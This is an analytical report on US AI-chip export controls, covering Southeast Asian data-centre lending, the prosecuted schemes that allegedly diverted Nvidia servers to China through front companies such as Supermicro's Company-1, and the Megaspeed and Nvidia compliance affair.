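Share prices measure the reaction most precisely, but they reflect what investors expect, not how lenders behave. On 17 November, shares in YTL Power, a Malaysian company that works with Nvidia, fell by nearly 10 percent, and shares in its parent, YTL Corp, fell by 8 percent (Latiff and Kok, *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data centre boom, shares tumble*, 2026). Two other Malaysian data-centre stocks, MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, fell by more than 19 percent at their lowest point that day (EconoTimes, *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule*, 2026). The rule did not cause all of the damage,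 because YTL Power had already lost an eighth of its value the week before, as investors tried to work out its exposure to Megaspeed.

Figures for total lending can't yet show an effect from the rule. Borrowers in Asia and the Pacific raised $36.9 billion for data centres between January and 2 December, 45 percent more than in 2025, but nearly all of that period came before the rule. Bankers and analysts told Reuters that lenders were being more careful but not retreating.

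Zankore's difficulties also have more than one cause. Its banks had planned to sell parts of the loan to other lenders by the end of October, and missed that date before the rule existed. Faisal (2026), in *Banks Balk at $3.1 Billion Nvidia-Backed AI Chip Loan as Syndication Stalls*, attributes the delay partly to unfinished terms for a contract under which Nvidia would buy computing capacity that Zankore could not sell. As with correspondent banking, not every stalled deal results from legal pressure.

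Most of the gloomier claims are forecasts by people with something at stake. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports two of them. Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy, expects that projects in Johor that depend heavily on Chinese customers "could face trouble securing funding". This is plausible, and the loans described above support it. An unnamed former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project thinks that up to half of the capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia may never be built. This is one person's guess, and the same person gives a reason to discount it. Operators may have reserved more electricity than they needed in order to lock in the price, so some of that capacity might never have been built anyway.

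Nobody knows how much business is at risk. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, estimates that 32 percent of live data center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China, based on known owners and tenants. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63 percent. Garcia Herrero is an economist at Natixis, a French bank that lends to Zankore, but the wide range suggests there is little data.

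There is even less evidence of a shift towards American tenants. The rule encourages one, because chips for American-owned companies can enter Malaysia without the new country licence. Bridge had already replaced Megaspeed with Zenlayer. Zenlayer has a Californian address, but it sells cloud services itself, so the final users may not be American. Garcia Herrero suggests watching whether large American cloud companies take the space that Chinese tenants leave.

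### Where refused customers go

The Treasury objects to de-risking mainly because it drives money out of the regulated financial system. A charity that loses its bank may send cash by courier, which no compliance officer will see. Similarly, a Chinese tenant turned away by a careful cloud provider may rent from one that doesn't screen its customers, or set up a front company in Singapore. If so, blanket refusal could reduce the trade but make what remains harder to monitor.

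Data-centre operators can also find other lenders. Fifteen Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion to a ByteDance loan, 64 percent of the total, and Garcia Herrero cites reports that the money is for data centres in Southeast Asia. Such banks have much less reason than Western ones to ask about Chinese tenants. Their loans can pay for a building in Johor, but the Nvidia chips inside still need a licence. Western banks therefore do less to strengthen the controls by refusing to lend than Nvidia or the server makers would by refusing to sell.

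### Whether clearer rules reduced refusals in banking

Regulators tried to slow the loss of correspondent accounts by explaining what they expected. *Closing the loop* (2020), a paper on bank supervision, describes an international plan to clarify the rules, strengthen the tools for checking customers and help the countries that had lost accounts. In August 2016 the US Treasury and bank regulators stated that American banks had no general duty to investigate the customers of the foreign banks they served. The number of correspondent relationships still fell for years. It might have fallen faster without the guidance, but there is no comparison group to test this.

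Legal exemptions have often failed when banks still feared making a mistake. For example, American sanctions on Iran exempt food and medicine, but many banks refused to process payments for them.

The American cannabis trade, which is legal in many states but not under federal law, is a more encouraging case. In February 2014 the Treasury told banks which checks to make and which reports to file if they served cannabis businesses. About 100 banks and credit unions served them that August, and more than 600 did by early 2019. More states also legalised cannabis in those years, so the guidance doesn't explain the whole increase. But unlike a general assurance, a list of specific steps gave banks something to show an examiner.

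The November rule only partly clarifies how an operator can protect itself. Above the threshold, a licence offers about as much protection as possible. Below it, BIS has not defined which checks are enough. The threshold is also useful only if an operator can tell which side of it a tenant is on, and two Singaporean tenants with 500 H100s each may turn out to have the same Chinese parent. A cautious operator may refuse both. BIS could reduce such refusals by promising not to penalise operators that complete a fixed list of checks on smaller tenants. To keep honest tenants from being refused, it would have to accept that the promise would also protect some operators fooled by front companies.

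### What data on refused customers would show

The Treasury recommended that the government analyse the notices banks send when they close the accounts of charities and money-transfer firms, including how much warning they give (Family Wealth Report). Nobody collects similar information on tenants refused computing services. A useful record would include each tenant's size, owners and country, the reason for the refusal, and whether the tenant had a chance to answer questions.

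Researchers could best distinguish careful screening from blanket refusal by looking at Chinese tenants just below the threshold. If operators screen carefully, many Chinese companies should keep renting up to 757 H100s, and contracts should cluster just under that number. If operators refuse all Chinese customers, those contracts will disappear along with the large ones, even though the rule allows them. Some clustering could also come from large users that split their orders between front companies, so researchers would have to check whether the tenants share owners or sources of payment.

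It would also help to know where refused tenants went. Suppose an operator turns away 100 small Chinese companies and 80 of them rent the same chips from a less careful provider within three months. The refusals would then have denied the chips to at most 20 companies and moved the other 80 to a provider where BIS is less likely to hear about a violation. If only ten found another provider, blanket refusal would greatly strengthen the control, though much of the burden would fall on lawful users.

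## Whether resellers are deceived or complicit

A Chinese company that banks and operators turn away can still get chips through a nominee buyer that claims to be the end user. When such an order is discovered, the seller usually says the buyer lied. Sceptics reply that a seller who profits from every order has little reason to check the buyer's claim. The dispute matters for policy because training and better records can help an honest seller, but a complicit one will only use them to make the false paperwork more convincing.

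American prosecutors have brought at least six chip-smuggling cases since August 2025, and their filings are the most detailed evidence on the question. In most of the schemes they describe, a customer in China supplies the money, a broker finds a company to pose as the buyer, and a freight firm moves the goods on. The seller may know nothing of this, may suspect it and not ask, or may help. Except where a defendant has pleaded guilty, these accounts are allegations.

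### The charges over Supermicro's servers

Prosecutors in New York unsealed the largest case on 19 March 2026. They charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded Supermicro in 1993 and was a director and senior vice president for business development; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) confirms that all three were associated with the company.

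According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian firm, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and delivered them through Taiwan, and Company-1 had them repacked and sent to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Of that, at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

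Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026), citing unnamed sources, identifies Company-1 as OBON, a company in Bangkok. OBON's server imports rose steeply just before the AI Diffusion Rule would have required permits for Thailand, which may explain the timing. US authorities have not publicly accused OBON of wrongdoing, and Bloomberg could not reach it for comment. The same sources named the Chinese company Alibaba as one of several final customers. Alibaba denies any involvement and denies doing business with Supermicro or OBON.

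Supermicro's compliance staff had doubts about Company-1 long before the arrests:

| Date | Event, according to the indictment |
|---|---|
| April to June 2024 | Company-1 brings Supermicro nearly $100 million in revenue |
| October 2024 | Supermicro audits Company-1 because its orders have grown so fast, and pauses shipments |
| April 2025 | Compliance staff pause shipments again, but soon lift the hold |
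| August 2025 | Supermicro's auditors count 2,107 servers, which prosecutors say were non-working replicas |
| A few days later | BIS asks for a hold on all shipments to Company-1 |
| December 2025 | Sun and another broker set out replicas for a Commerce Department inspection |

Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to have the holds lifted. Chang also arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make it seem that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). During the August visit, Company-1 paid for one of the auditors to be entertained elsewhere. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that in December, Sun allegedly answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant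 at the buyer's law firm. Surveillance cameras had recorded the preparations.

The compliance staff stopped shipments twice and then ordered another review, so it seems unfair to them to say, as one comment quoted by Fortune (2026) did, that the compliance function had apparently not detected the scheme. They were looking at fast growth and too little space, which are both on BIS's list of warning signs. If the charges are true, these employees were deceived by colleagues who outranked them, and the company as a whole was partly deceived and partly complicit.

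Supermicro's chief executive, Charles Liang, maintains that the company was a victim. In August 2026, a board inquiry found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme, according to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*. The company dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies, but published few details of the inquiry. An earlier inquiry, in 2024, examined 11 export transactions and found no sign of diversion, although the alleged scheme was already under way.

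Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reports that Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026. The court first postponed his trial from November 2026 to March 2027, and EconoTimes now gives 3 May 2027 as his next court date. Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Sun must provide information and testify if prosecutors ask, and is due to be sentenced in September 2027. The plea is strong evidence of a scheme, but it doesn't establish what Liaw knew. Sun may also hope for a shorter sentence, which would be a reason to give testimony that pleases the prosecution.

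### Fronts inside the United States

In most of the other cases the alleged front was an American company. A sale from one American company to another is not an export, so the seller needs no licence and has less reason to ask where the chips will end up.

The largest case with an American front to produce a guilty plea came from an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the Department of Justice, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Hao Global bought from Lenovo, which is not a defendant. Dallas Express reports that Hsu and the company received more than $50 million in transfers from China, and that the court had scheduled Hsu's sentencing for February 2026.

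The same investigation led to charges against Benlin Yuan, who ran an IT services company in Virginia, and Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York. Both allegedly conspired with employees of a Hong Kong logistics firm, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025). Prosecutors say that workers at an American warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with those of a brand that does not exist.

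ALX Solutions, a small company near Los Angeles, allegedly sent chips to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia that passed them on to China. Firms in Hong Kong and China, rather than the freight companies, paid ALX, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024, according to Al Jazeera's *US charges Chinese nationals with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*. Investigators also found messages about shipping through Malaysia on the phones of the two defendants, Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, the Department of Justice announced in August 2025. Nvidia responded that the case showed that smuggling is "a nonstarter", but the later cases make that hard to accept.

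The most recent arrest was that of Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer, another Los Angeles-area company. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes his indictment on charges of sending servers to China through other countries with false paperwork. *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026) names those countries as Malaysia and Singapore, and CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of US$300 million* (2026) dates the shipments to 2023 and 2024.

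EconoTimes reports that in one of the Los Angeles cases, the paperwork looked valid when the goods left because exports to Malaysia and Singapore did not then require a licence. A customs officer reading the paperwork would have had no obvious reason to stop the shipment. Since November 2026 most such shipments have needed a licence, so a front company would have to deceive BIS as well as the seller.

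The clearest allegation of a complicit reseller comes from Florida. According to the Department of Justice, Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, bought Nvidia chips but never took part in a property deal. Its supplier was Brian Raymond, whom Fortune (2025) describes as the sole owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia's products. In November 2025, prosecutors charged Raymond and three others with a conspiracy that sent 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to China. Raymond allegedly knew why an estate agent wanted data-centre chips, which a supplier outside the conspiracy might have questioned.

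Only one of the six cases involves a failed order. Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English allegedly tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, 600 of them with controlled chips, for a supposed customer in Thailand. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes the intended seller as a California hardware company. The sale fell through because the chip maker could not verify the Thai customer, and a second attempt also failed. In CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, Nvidia said the would-be smugglers had failed its checks and received no chips from it.

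| Front | Seller | Whom the front deceived | Who allegedly knew | Main evidence | Value | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-1, reportedly OBON | Supermicro | Supermicro's compliance staff; US inspectors failed to confirm the real servers | Liaw, Chang, Sun and Company-1 executives | Replica servers on camera; encrypted messages | $2.5 billion sold to Company-1 | Sun guilty plea; Liaw not guilty plea; Chang at large |
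| Hao Global | Lenovo | Apparently Lenovo | Hsu | Transfers from China | At least $160 million, including attempts | Guilty pleas by Hsu and the company; Yuan and Gong charged separately |
| ALX Solutions | – | US export authorities | Geng and Yang | Payments from firms that did not receive the goods; phone messages | At least $1 million in payments | Charged August 2025 |
| Earthmade Computer | – | US export authorities | Lui | False paperwork | More than $300 million | Arrested October 2026 |
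| Janford Realtor | Raymond's distributor | US export authorities | Raymond, Ho, Li and Chen | No property business | About $3.9 million | Charged November 2025 |
| Supposed Thai customer | California hardware company | Nobody for long | Zheng, Kelly and English | A customer that the chip maker could not verify | $170 million attempted | Charged March 2026 |

EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in five American cases. These have produced several guilty pleas, some judgments and one ruling that excluded key prosecution evidence.

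### What the sellers did

The sellers' conduct varied a good deal. The California company's order collapsed once the chip maker looked for the customer. Supermicro paused and then resumed. Lenovo sold to Hao Global, and Raymond allegedly helped. Nvidia says its checks have led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers, so it may have reported the Thai order to the authorities, though charges took almost two and a half years.

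The Thai order and the Supermicro case differed in who controlled the check. No salesperson whose commission depended on the server maker's order handled Nvidia's review. At Supermicro, prosecutors say, the people who wanted the sale could influence the choice of auditor and the papers the auditor saw. A check by a second company, or by staff who don't answer to the sales department, is harder to corrupt. Two cases can't prove this, but banks and accountants normally organise their own controls this way.

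Most of the warning signs look obvious in hindsight because prosecutors select the facts that turned out to matter. A seller sees those facts among thousands of honest orders from fast-growing companies. Different firms also held different pieces of the evidence. ALX's bank could see that Chinese companies were paying ALX, but a server maker that sold to ALX would have seen only a payment from an American customer. Similarly, Lenovo would not ordinarily see the transfers Hao Global received.

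Almost no defendant in these cases is a seller who suspected something and chose not to ask. Such sellers may well exist, but prosecutors have to prove a wilful violation. They therefore prefer defendants who wrote down what they were doing, and a careful seller who never asked leaves few messages. As a result, the criminal cases probably exaggerate how neatly resellers divide into conspirators and innocent victims.

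### What the cases suggest about the four explanations

Most of the alleged trade in these cases, by value, went through a customer with a good deal to lose. Company-1's purchases make up more than 80 percent of the value of the goods, and it was at one point Supermicro's eleventh most profitable customer. If it was OBON, it had also helped to create Siam AI, the company behind Thailand's national AI cloud. Siam AI denies any part in the matter. If fear of losing money kept companies from breaking export controls, we would expect front companies to be new firms with nothing to lose. Janford roughly fits that description, since it had no real business to protect.

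That may be because very large orders need a plausible customer. An unknown company that asked for $500 million of servers in a month would attract attention, while an established buyer with friends inside the seller might be able to buy them. A cheap shell company may be enough to buy a few hundred chips. But a single case accounts for most of the total, and another of the same size could change the pattern.

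The threat of prison did not stop the people who have pleaded guilty, or the others if the charges against them are true. Liaw lived in California and faces up to 20 years in prison. These cases are weak evidence of how well prison deters people in general, because anyone it deterred never became a defendant. They do show that a seller's large assets and American headquarters are not enough to prevent violations when employees expect to gain from a deal without being caught.

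The United States charged or arrested few people who stayed abroad. Of the 16 people charged in the six cases, 15 were arrested or surrendered in the United States. Officers arrested Sun, a Taiwanese citizen, in California. Chang stayed in Taiwan, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. No executive of Company-1 is among the defendants.

In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine other people, including one Nvidia employee and two Supermicro employees, over illegal exports of AI servers to China, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). The prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers with B300 chips reached China. Together with the fraud charges in Singapore, this supports the view that a home government can act against people on its own territory when American prosecutors cannot. Thailand is a contrast so far, since its government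 declined to comment when Bloomberg asked about OBON.

The cases also support the idea that firms act on what they can see, although what they see may be false. Supermicro's staff acted on good information when they had it, but other people then allegedly gave them false information. Better lists of warning signs would not have helped much with that, but an auditor who chose the date of the visit and switched on the machines might have helped.

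### Why prosecuted cases are a skewed sample

Researchers can't treat these six cases as typical, because they are the ones that investigators discovered and could take to court. Suppose there are 100 smuggling schemes, half run from the United States and half from abroad. If prosecutors charge 40 percent of the American schemes and 4 percent of the foreign ones, they will bring 20 American cases and two foreign ones. Anyone who read only the court files would conclude that about 91 percent of schemes are American, rather than half.

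The bias matters especially for foreign intermediaries. A reseller in Kuala Lumpur who sells to another company in Kuala Lumpur may never send an email through an American server, travel to California or employ anyone who does either. The American record contains many front companies in Texas, Florida and California partly because the FBI can search their offices.

It is harder to say whether the sample exaggerates complicity, because complicity could make a scheme either less or more likely to be discovered, and nobody has measured either effect. An accomplice inside the seller can lift a hold or warn the others. But a scheme with more participants also produces more messages and more people who might give evidence against the rest, as Sun has agreed to do.

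Honest refusals are almost certainly underrepresented in the court record, because a company that turns away a suspicious buyer usually leaves nothing to prosecute, and the buyer tries elsewhere. Zheng, Kelly and English are an exception, perhaps because their order was so large and they tried more than once.

### What random audits would add

BIS officers sensibly carry out end-use checks where they expect trouble, so the share of checks that fail is a poor estimate of how common diversion is overall. To estimate that, auditors would have to check chips picked at random from sales records.

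Even a modest random sample would be informative. If auditors looked for 300 servers from 300 different buyers and found every one, they could be 95 percent confident that less than about 1 percent of buyers had diverted the server being checked. If they checked 400 buyers and found that 40 no longer had theirs, they would estimate the share at 10 percent, give or take three points. The high end of published estimates of the number of smuggled chips is at least five times the low end.

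The sample has to be large and spread across many buyers. Servers disappear in batches, so checking 300 servers from three customers would reveal little more than checking one from each. If one in twenty of Supermicro's export transactions in 2024 had involved diversion, a random sample of 11 would have had a 57 percent chance of including none of them. The clean result of that year's review was therefore weak evidence that no diversion had occurred, even before allowing for forged papers.

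Auditors would need to see the machines running and confirm that each chip is the one the manufacturer sold, for instance by using the secret key in its hardware. Counting boxes would not be enough, as the 2,107 servers in the August 2025 audit suggest. Neither the buyer nor the seller should choose the auditor or know the audit date far in advance.

Audits could also help tell deceived sellers from complicit ones. Suppose auditors check 200 customers of each of two distributors that sell similar products in the same countries. Four of the first distributor's customers can't produce their servers, compared with 30 of the second's. Bad luck is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The second distributor is either careless or involved, and investigators would know to read its emails. If missing servers were spread evenly across sellers, deception would be the more likely explanation for most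 of them.

Audits would be difficult to carry out. American officers need the host government's permission to enter a site in Malaysia or Thailand, and a private auditor needs the owner's permission unless the sales contract provides for inspections. Owners who refuse may be hiding something or only protecting their customers' secrets, so researchers would have to report refusals separately instead of counting the chips as present or missing. Like location checks, audits would also miss remote access.

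## The Megaspeed case

More is known about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, than about any other foreign intermediary, though prosecutors have not charged it with any crime and so it isn't among the six American smuggling cases. Reporters have traced its purchases through customs records, two governments have described their investigations, and Nvidia's chief executive and top lawyer have answered questions about it in Congress. These accounts cover the whole supply chain, from Nvidia through Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, to data centres in Johor and a reported customer, the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

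### Origin, owners and purchases

Megaspeed began as the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company whose owners include China's central government and several local governments, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025). 7Road split it off in 2023, and Alice Huang, formerly executive director of a Shanghai fund that had invested in 7Road, took control. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that Swiftdata, a newly formed Singaporean company, became Megaspeed's sole owner in November 2023. The only listed director of both Megaspeed and Swiftdata is the same Singaporean man.

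In the same month, Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner and the headquarters test took effect. By then, Megaspeed no longer had a Chinese parent on paper. It had taken its new name and owner in March, seven months before BIS announced the test, which counts against the idea that 7Road arranged the split to get round it.

Between June 2024 and June 2025, Speedmatrix received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology worth nearly $2 billion. Liang cites a Bloomberg total of at least $4.6 billion for all of Megaspeed's affiliates up to November 2025. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) gives $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion for more than 136,000 chips, or roughly $34,000 each.

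Most of Speedmatrix's chips came from Aivres, a Californian server maker. Aivres belongs to Inspur, a Chinese company that BIS put on the Entity List in 2023. The listing did not stop Aivres from buying Nvidia's chips, because Aivres is an American company. In the main sales, therefore, a Chinese company's American subsidiary sold to a Chinese company's former subsidiary, and the headquarters test covered neither company.

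In 2025 nobody outside Megaspeed seemed to know where its money came from. *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, gives a partial answer. An unnamed person told Reuters that Apex, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, had paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing capacity in Southeast Asia. The same person said such prepayments were common in the industry. The Financial Times reported that Speedmatrix had pledged its entire business to Apex as security. Company filings confirm that Apex has a claim on Speedmatrix but do not disclose the size of the claim.

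The sources for the main dates vary in reliability. The most reliable is a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026).

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an inquiry into Megaspeed | Official |
| September 2024 | A BIS official visits its Malaysian data centre and finds Nvidia equipment still in boxes | Press, citing unnamed people |
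| February 2025 | Singapore starts to investigate possible false declarations | Official |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Official |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | Official, but Nvidia's top lawyer reportedly gave a later date |
| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singaporean officers check Megaspeed in Singapore and interview Alice Huang | Official |
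| After the check | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal inquiry | Official |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS adds Megaspeed and six other firms to the Entity List | Official |

### What Megaspeed may have done

The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian company YTL, according to Tan. If Megaspeed only rented out chips in this way, it probably broke no American export rule, because such rentals were generally lawful until November 2026.

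Shipping the servers on to China without a licence would have been illegal. American officials worried about the servers still in boxes because some companies show equipment to inspectors and then send it elsewhere. But servers also stay in boxes when a data centre isn't ready for them, and the officials had no conclusive evidence of diversion. In September 2026 C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that had reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It discussed Megaspeed separately, as an example of opaque ownership.

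The original purchases could also have been illegal if Megaspeed was run from China, because the headquarters test would then have required a licence. A human resources manager in Singapore told The New York Times that most of Megaspeed's directors were based in China and seldom visited, and that most of its clients were Chinese. This is some evidence that Megaspeed was headquartered in China, but no authority has publicly found that it was.

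Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and the Chinese government denies that the company helped Chinese customers get round the controls. BIS did not have to resolve this dispute before listing the companies. It based the listing on a "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved" in diversion, and did not state that any had occurred. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous", denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted chips, and promised to challenge the listing through every legal avenue.

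The other listed firms are Swiftdata, Speedmatrix, MSFusion (a second Malaysian subsidiary), a Thai subsidiary and PT Megaspeed International. PT Megaspeed International is Indonesian, though some press accounts placed it in Malaysia, where the authorities have no record of it as a data-centre operator or tenant. A supplier screening customers by country could easily make the same mistake.

Electricity capacity gives a rough check on whether Megaspeed kept its chips in data centres to rent out or shipped them elsewhere. If its 136,000 chips were all H100s, they would need about 180 megawatts. The 68.4 megawatts it had reserved from Bridge Data Centres would have been enough for about 52,000. The remaining 84,000 would be at its other sites in Malaysia and Indonesia, in storage, or somewhere export controls prohibit. Nobody has published a full count. On 12 November Megaspeed said an American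 law firm would inventory its chips.

### What Nvidia knew

American officials shared their concerns about Megaspeed with Nvidia after the September 2024 inspection, according to three people who spoke to The New York Times. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told Congress that the authorities also sought records related to Megaspeed late that year, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). Megaspeed had bought about $1 billion of Nvidia technology by the end of September 2024 and bought roughly another $1 billion over the next nine months.

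Nvidia's compliance team looked into Megaspeed and concluded that it belonged to a company based outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. Nvidia staff visited Megaspeed's sites several times and found no diversion. In October 2025 a spokesman described Megaspeed as "a small commercial cloud", which is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's finding that it was the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

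The finding about shareholders may well have been correct, but Apex's prepayment and its claim on Speedmatrix may have given Alibaba more influence than a shareholder would have had. A reporter learned about the absent directors and Chinese clients by visiting the office and asking. Nvidia could have done the same, but even if it had learned that Megaspeed rented to Alibaba, the law at the time would still have allowed it to sell Megaspeed chips.

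Revenue is a weak explanation for Nvidia's patience, since the $2 billion of purchases was less than 2 percent of its annual data centre revenue and other customers wanted the chips. Congress has focused on a personal motive, because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026) describes a 2025 meeting at which the two of them, two senior Nvidia executives and a Megaspeed lawyer discussed Singapore's investigation.

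Teter understood that Nvidia's executives wanted him to find out what was going on. He spoke to Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer, then contacted BIS, whose enforcement officials told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information on an ongoing investigation. Asked whether Jensen Huang had wanted this done as a favour to Alice Huang, Teter replied that one "must consider the possibility". This account comes from a summary by the committee's Republican majority, whose chairman has been pressing Nvidia over the affair.

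As at Supermicro, the person with a reason to protect the customer outranked the person responsible for the check. But Teter says he recommended the sales block and that Huang accepted it. Huang instead says he learned of the block "quite a bit later", as quoted in Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026). Either way, the relationship did not prevent the block, though it may have delayed it. Huang also could not recall what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed or why it stopped selling to the company, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026).

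The reported dates of the block suggest different motives. The two departments and Nvidia date it to June 2025, within weeks of the request for records, which points to government pressure. According to the committee, Teter said he ordered it in October, the month The New York Times published its investigation, in which case publicity might have been the cause. Trade records show that Megaspeed had stopped receiving advanced chips by late July, which fits the earlier date better, though Megaspeed may simply have stopped ordering them.

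Teter also indicated that Nvidia may not have told server makers about the block. Speedmatrix got most of its chips from a server maker, so a block on Nvidia's own sales alone would have missed Speedmatrix's main supplier. Faisal (2026), in *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*, found that Nvidia's directory still listed Megaspeed as a cloud partner the day after BIS blacklisted it.

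### What the hosts and Megaspeed stood to lose

Bridge dropped Megaspeed as a tenant nine months before the Entity List addition, when no American rule required it to. Bridge depended on large loans and was about to seek more, so keeping a tenant under investigation could have cost far more than replacing it. Much less is public about what YTL knew of Speedmatrix's customers.

Megaspeed knew its customers best and had a substantial business to lose. Speedmatrix had assets of 8.8 billion ringgit (a little over $2 billion) at the end of 2024, and Morgan Stanley had projected that Megaspeed would buy up to $3.2 billion of Nvidia's best computers the following year. On the dependence view, such a company should be careful.

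If Speedmatrix failed, Alibaba's subsidiary Apex might take most of what was left through its claim, so Megaspeed's recorded owner could have had much less at stake than the company's size suggests. A supplier that judges a customer by its assets should also check who has a claim on them.

### What Singapore and Malaysia did

Singapore opened its investigation before Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and it took part in the June 2025 site check. It is investigating Megaspeed and six people linked to it over possible false declarations in buying servers. An American supplier's files are likely to show what a buyer told it, so Singapore needed American help. It asked for help in September 2025, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), and says it received only "limited" information or assistance.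 Singapore seems to have been willing to act without much American encouragement, but it had not charged Megaspeed by late November 2026.

American officials also told Malaysia of their concerns after the September 2024 visit. Malaysia introduced its export permit in July 2025, but did not open a public investigation of Speedmatrix until November 2026. It advised data centres to shut the company out only after the listing. The private warning evidently had less effect on Malaysia than the public American decision.

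### Why the listing took so long

BIS listed Megaspeed 26 months after its official saw the boxes and 17 months after the reported date of Nvidia's block. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US blacklists Megaspeed* that four departments had wanted the listing for months. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that "commerce has the pen", meaning that the decision was up to the Commerce Department. Axios reported that Bessent had confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at the White House about the delay, but the Commerce Department denies it. President Trump said that Lutnick "might have delayed it".

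Some suspect that Nvidia slowed the investigation. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report on the events. According to an unnamed Commerce official, Teter emailed BIS investigators in August 2025 and said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The investigators declined to meet, and Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Later that year, Commerce paused its investigation at the Justice Department's request.

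A request from prosecutors running their own inquiry is enough to explain the pause, even though it followed the emails. The Commerce Department also says it followed proper procedure. House Democrats are examining whether Nvidia's contacts influenced the investigation, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026).

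The delay may have a more general cause. Faisal, citing Reuters, reports that BIS had added no one to the Entity List since October 2025. The United States and China agreed a trade truce at about that time, and Washington may have avoided new listings to protect it. That would explain the last 13 months of the delay without assuming any favour to Nvidia, but it would not explain the months before.

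The delay probably let few new chips through, because deliveries had already dwindled. But until November 2026, suppliers other than Nvidia could lawfully sell spare parts and software to Megaspeed for its existing machines.

### Which explanations the case supports

Dependence on supply and finance is the best-supported explanation in this case. Megaspeed's purchases stopped in mid-2025, although it faced no charge, fine or listing at the time, and Bridge later dropped it while seeking bank financing. But Nvidia seems to have cut off supply only after the US government asked for its records, so it was passing on government pressure more than acting as an independent check.

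The case only partly supports the view that firms act on what they can see. Nvidia checked shareholders and missed, or did not pursue, other signs of Chinese influence. Some of those signs were easy to find, so a lack of information is a weak excuse. Better information might not have changed Nvidia's decision either, because selling to a company that rented chips to Alibaba was lawful.

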